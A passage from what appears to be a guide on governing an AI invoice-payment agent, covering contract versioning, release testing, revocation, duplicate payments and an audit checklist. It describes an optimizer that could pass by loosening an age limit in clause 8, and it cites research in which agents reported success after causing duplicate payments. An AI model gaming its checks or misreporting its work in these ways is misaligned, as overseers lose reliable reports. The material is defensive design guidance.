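| The agent gets a new source, such as a contracts archive | Yes, because clause 6 excludes it | Every test that could involve the source, plus hostile text planted in it | Head of accounts payable and the source's owner |
| A tool changes | Only if it has new effects or recipients | Every test that uses the tool, and the direct attempts | IT; also the head of accounts payable if the contract changes |
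| The provider replaces the model | No | Everything | Head of accounts payable, on the test results |
| Finance changes the approval limit | No, because clause 13 refers to the policy | The boundary tests, at the new limit | Finance |
| Finance requires two approvers for new vendors | Yes | Every test that involves approval | Head of accounts payable and finance |

Song issues a new contract version only when the required behavior changes. A separate *release manifest* lists the exact combination of model, prompt, tools and contract in use, so the team can return to the previous combination if a release goes wrong. A model replacement counts as a release and needs testing, even when the provider forces it on the company. Clause numbers never change and are never reused, so "Clause 16" in an old log still refers to the same rule.

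To compare two releases, the team runs both on the same cases and counts those where the results differ. Let a be the number of cases that only the new release passes, and b the number that only the old one passes. McNemar's test computes

χ² = (|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

Song applies a statistical test to quality but allows no exceptions on safety. If the new release fixes 20 cases and breaks 5, the test statistic is (20 − 5 − 1)²/(20 + 5) = 7.84. A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the two releases were equally good, so the new one is probably better on average. But the company still shouldn't release it if one of the five broken cases is a payment to a fraudster.

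Daily use will also expose gaps that the tests missed. Suppose a vendor sends a credit note, which reduces what the company owes. The contract covers only invoices, so the owner has to decide what the agent should do with it. If the agent instead misreads an ordinary order, the engineers have to fix the agent, not the contract. Song classifies every production run this way, including those that seem successful, because a fluent answer to a request outside the contract produces no error message.

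### Who may edit the terms

Software can now rewrite an agent's prompt automatically, using the tests the agent failed as a guide. Song lets such an *optimizer* propose changes but never lets it alter the criteria that determine its score. Suppose the invoice agent misses its target because it refers too many invoices with old directory entries. An optimizer could improve the agent's handling of the other invoices, or it could raise the age limit in clause 8 from 12 months to 36. Raising the limit is much easier and would eliminate the failures, but it would also remove the protection the limit provides. An optimizer that selects changes only by their effect on the score could still choose it.

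A team with a deadline has the same temptation. Song therefore requires the business owner to approve the intended behavior, and a formal review, rather than the author, to set the contract's status. Nobody may delete a failing test case to get a release approved. The team also hides some cases from whoever tunes the prompt, and replaces any hidden case that someone has inspected to fix a fault.

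The 12-month age limit may still be wrong. If vendors almost never change banks, it could create a lot of needless work. Purchasing and the head of accounts payable can then raise the limit, knowing that they are accepting more risk.

### What withdrawal can still stop

The head of accounts payable may withdraw the contract early under clause 25. What this achieves depends, as Zhou and Zhang point out, on how far each operation has progressed:

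| Stage | What the company can still do |
|---|---|
| The agent hasn't read the data | Refuse the read |
| The data is in memory, a summary or another copy | Delete it or block its use, wherever the company controls the copy |
| The agent has submitted a request | Ask the service to cancel it, which may be too late |
| The message has arrived, or the payment is complete | Ask for deletion or a refund, which doesn't undo a disclosure |

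Stored copies need their own rule because marking something as revoked may have no effect. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five agent-memory systems an old policy and its replacement. Two systems, one of them only with a non-default setting, always returned the revoked policy and ranked it above the current one. Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Prompting the agents to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the context showed which policy was superseded. A filter that withheld revoked records from the agents lowered it to zero.

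The filter works only if records are marked correctly. When Shen and colleagues entered the policy change as ordinary text, three of the systems kept both policies and never recorded that one had replaced the other. A company that lets its agent keep memories should therefore mark withdrawn records itself. The invoice agent saves no memory, but its notes to reviewers also contain derived information. If a directory entry turns out to be false, the company can use the log to find all the invoices and notes that relied on that version.

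A request that an agent has already submitted can still be carried out after the agent's task appears to have been stopped. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a task whose program has ended, whose token no longer works, and whose cancellation the service has acknowledged. A message already waiting in a queue can still trigger the action. They add a *fence* at the service that carries out the action. Once the fence is in place, the service rejects anything under the old authorization. In their small test suite, an already scheduled action went through in the three runs without a fence and was rejected in the runs with one.

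Zhu and Wang also allow a third result besides "stopped" and "not stopped". If evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and it stays that way no matter how much time passes.

### A payment with an unknown outcome

Suppose purchasing has confirmed the vendor's new account and the reviewer has approved the 7,200 euros. The harness sends the order, but no reply arrives. Then the vendor withdraws the invoice, and finance revokes the grant:

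```
14:00:00  order    pay 7,200 euros, key 4417-1, grant version 3
14:00:30  timeout  no reply from the payment service
14:02:00  revoke   grant version 3
```

The order may have failed, it may have gone through with only the reply lost, or it may still be on its way. Revocation prevents a new attempt but doesn't show which of these happened.

Without the revocation, the harness could resend the order with the same *idempotency key* (here 4417-1), an identifier used to detect duplicates. In *RetryBench*, Liu and colleagues accept a retry only if it has this protection or if there is proof that the first attempt had no effect and can't have one later. A search that finds no payment doesn't prove this.

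*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) compared lost replies with delayed requests in 25,930 simulated episodes. When a request had gone through and only the reply was lost, leading models checked before retrying and almost never repeated the request (0.5%). When the request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, and the models caused a duplicate in 56% of episodes. Offering idempotency keys for every such action cut duplicates from 28% to 4% across the faults tested. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so an agent's report is poor evidence that it acted only once.

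After the revocation, even a retry with the key is wrong. The key prevents a second payment, but if the first order failed, the retry would make the payment that finance has just forbidden. The harness has to ask the payment service what happened. That is also an access, so the contract should let the harness check on requests it has already sent after the grant ends. The next step depends on the answer:

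| Answer from the payment service | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Paid before 14:02 | Records an authorized payment and asks the vendor for a refund |
| Paid after 14:02 | Asks for a refund and investigates why the service accepted a revoked grant |
| Failed, and can't go through later | Releases the reserved 7,200 euros and closes the case |
| Still pending | Asks the service to cancel it and keeps the money reserved |
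| Not found, or no answer | Keeps the case open and the money reserved, and has someone check with the bank |

Waiting resolves the case in the last row only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. In Li's tests, a two-minute wait was enough when requests took at most 90 seconds to arrive. When delays ranged up to two hours, policies that waited an hour before checking still produced duplicates in 16% of episodes.

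The case also shows a gap in clause 25, which sends open invoices to a reviewer when the contract ends. A reviewer who sees invoice 4417 listed as unpaid might pay it by hand while the first order is still on its way. The clause should require the harness to pass on every unresolved request, with its key and grant version. The 30-day limit in clause 24 needs the same addition.

### Judging someone else's contract

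A reader who didn't write the contract should first ask who tested it. Hsu and colleagues distinguish a claim that rests only on the company's documents and settings, one that the company has tested itself, and one that a qualified outsider has tested. They also want each entry to show whether someone measured it, read it from the settings, copied it from a document or simply vouched for it. The reader can then check these points:

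| What to check | Visible sign of failure |
|---|---|
| The contract lists every source and its version | The log contains a source that the contract doesn't mention, or just "company policy" |
| Evidential trust and instruction authority are separate | Each source has a single rating, such as "trusted" |
| The permitted use excludes something tempting | Nobody can name a use that the wording rules out |
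| Code outside the model enforces the serious prohibitions | The rule appears only in the prompt |
| Failed lookups differ from empty results | Both appear as a blank or a zero |
| The tests cover all four groups, with repeated trials | The test report gives one average from one run |
| The results include avoidable abstentions | The agent has no violations, and reviewers handle nearly every case |
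| Forbidden actions are impossible, not just absent from the log | A script with the agent's credentials can carry them out |
| Human approval is a real check | Reviewers approve within seconds and never reject anything |
| The tests apply to the current system | The model or tool versions in use differ from those in the test report |
| Someone independent of the agent's tuning approves the terms | A limit became looser just before a failing test passed |
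| Withdrawal covers copies and pending requests | The status is "revoked", but nobody knows whether the last payment went through |
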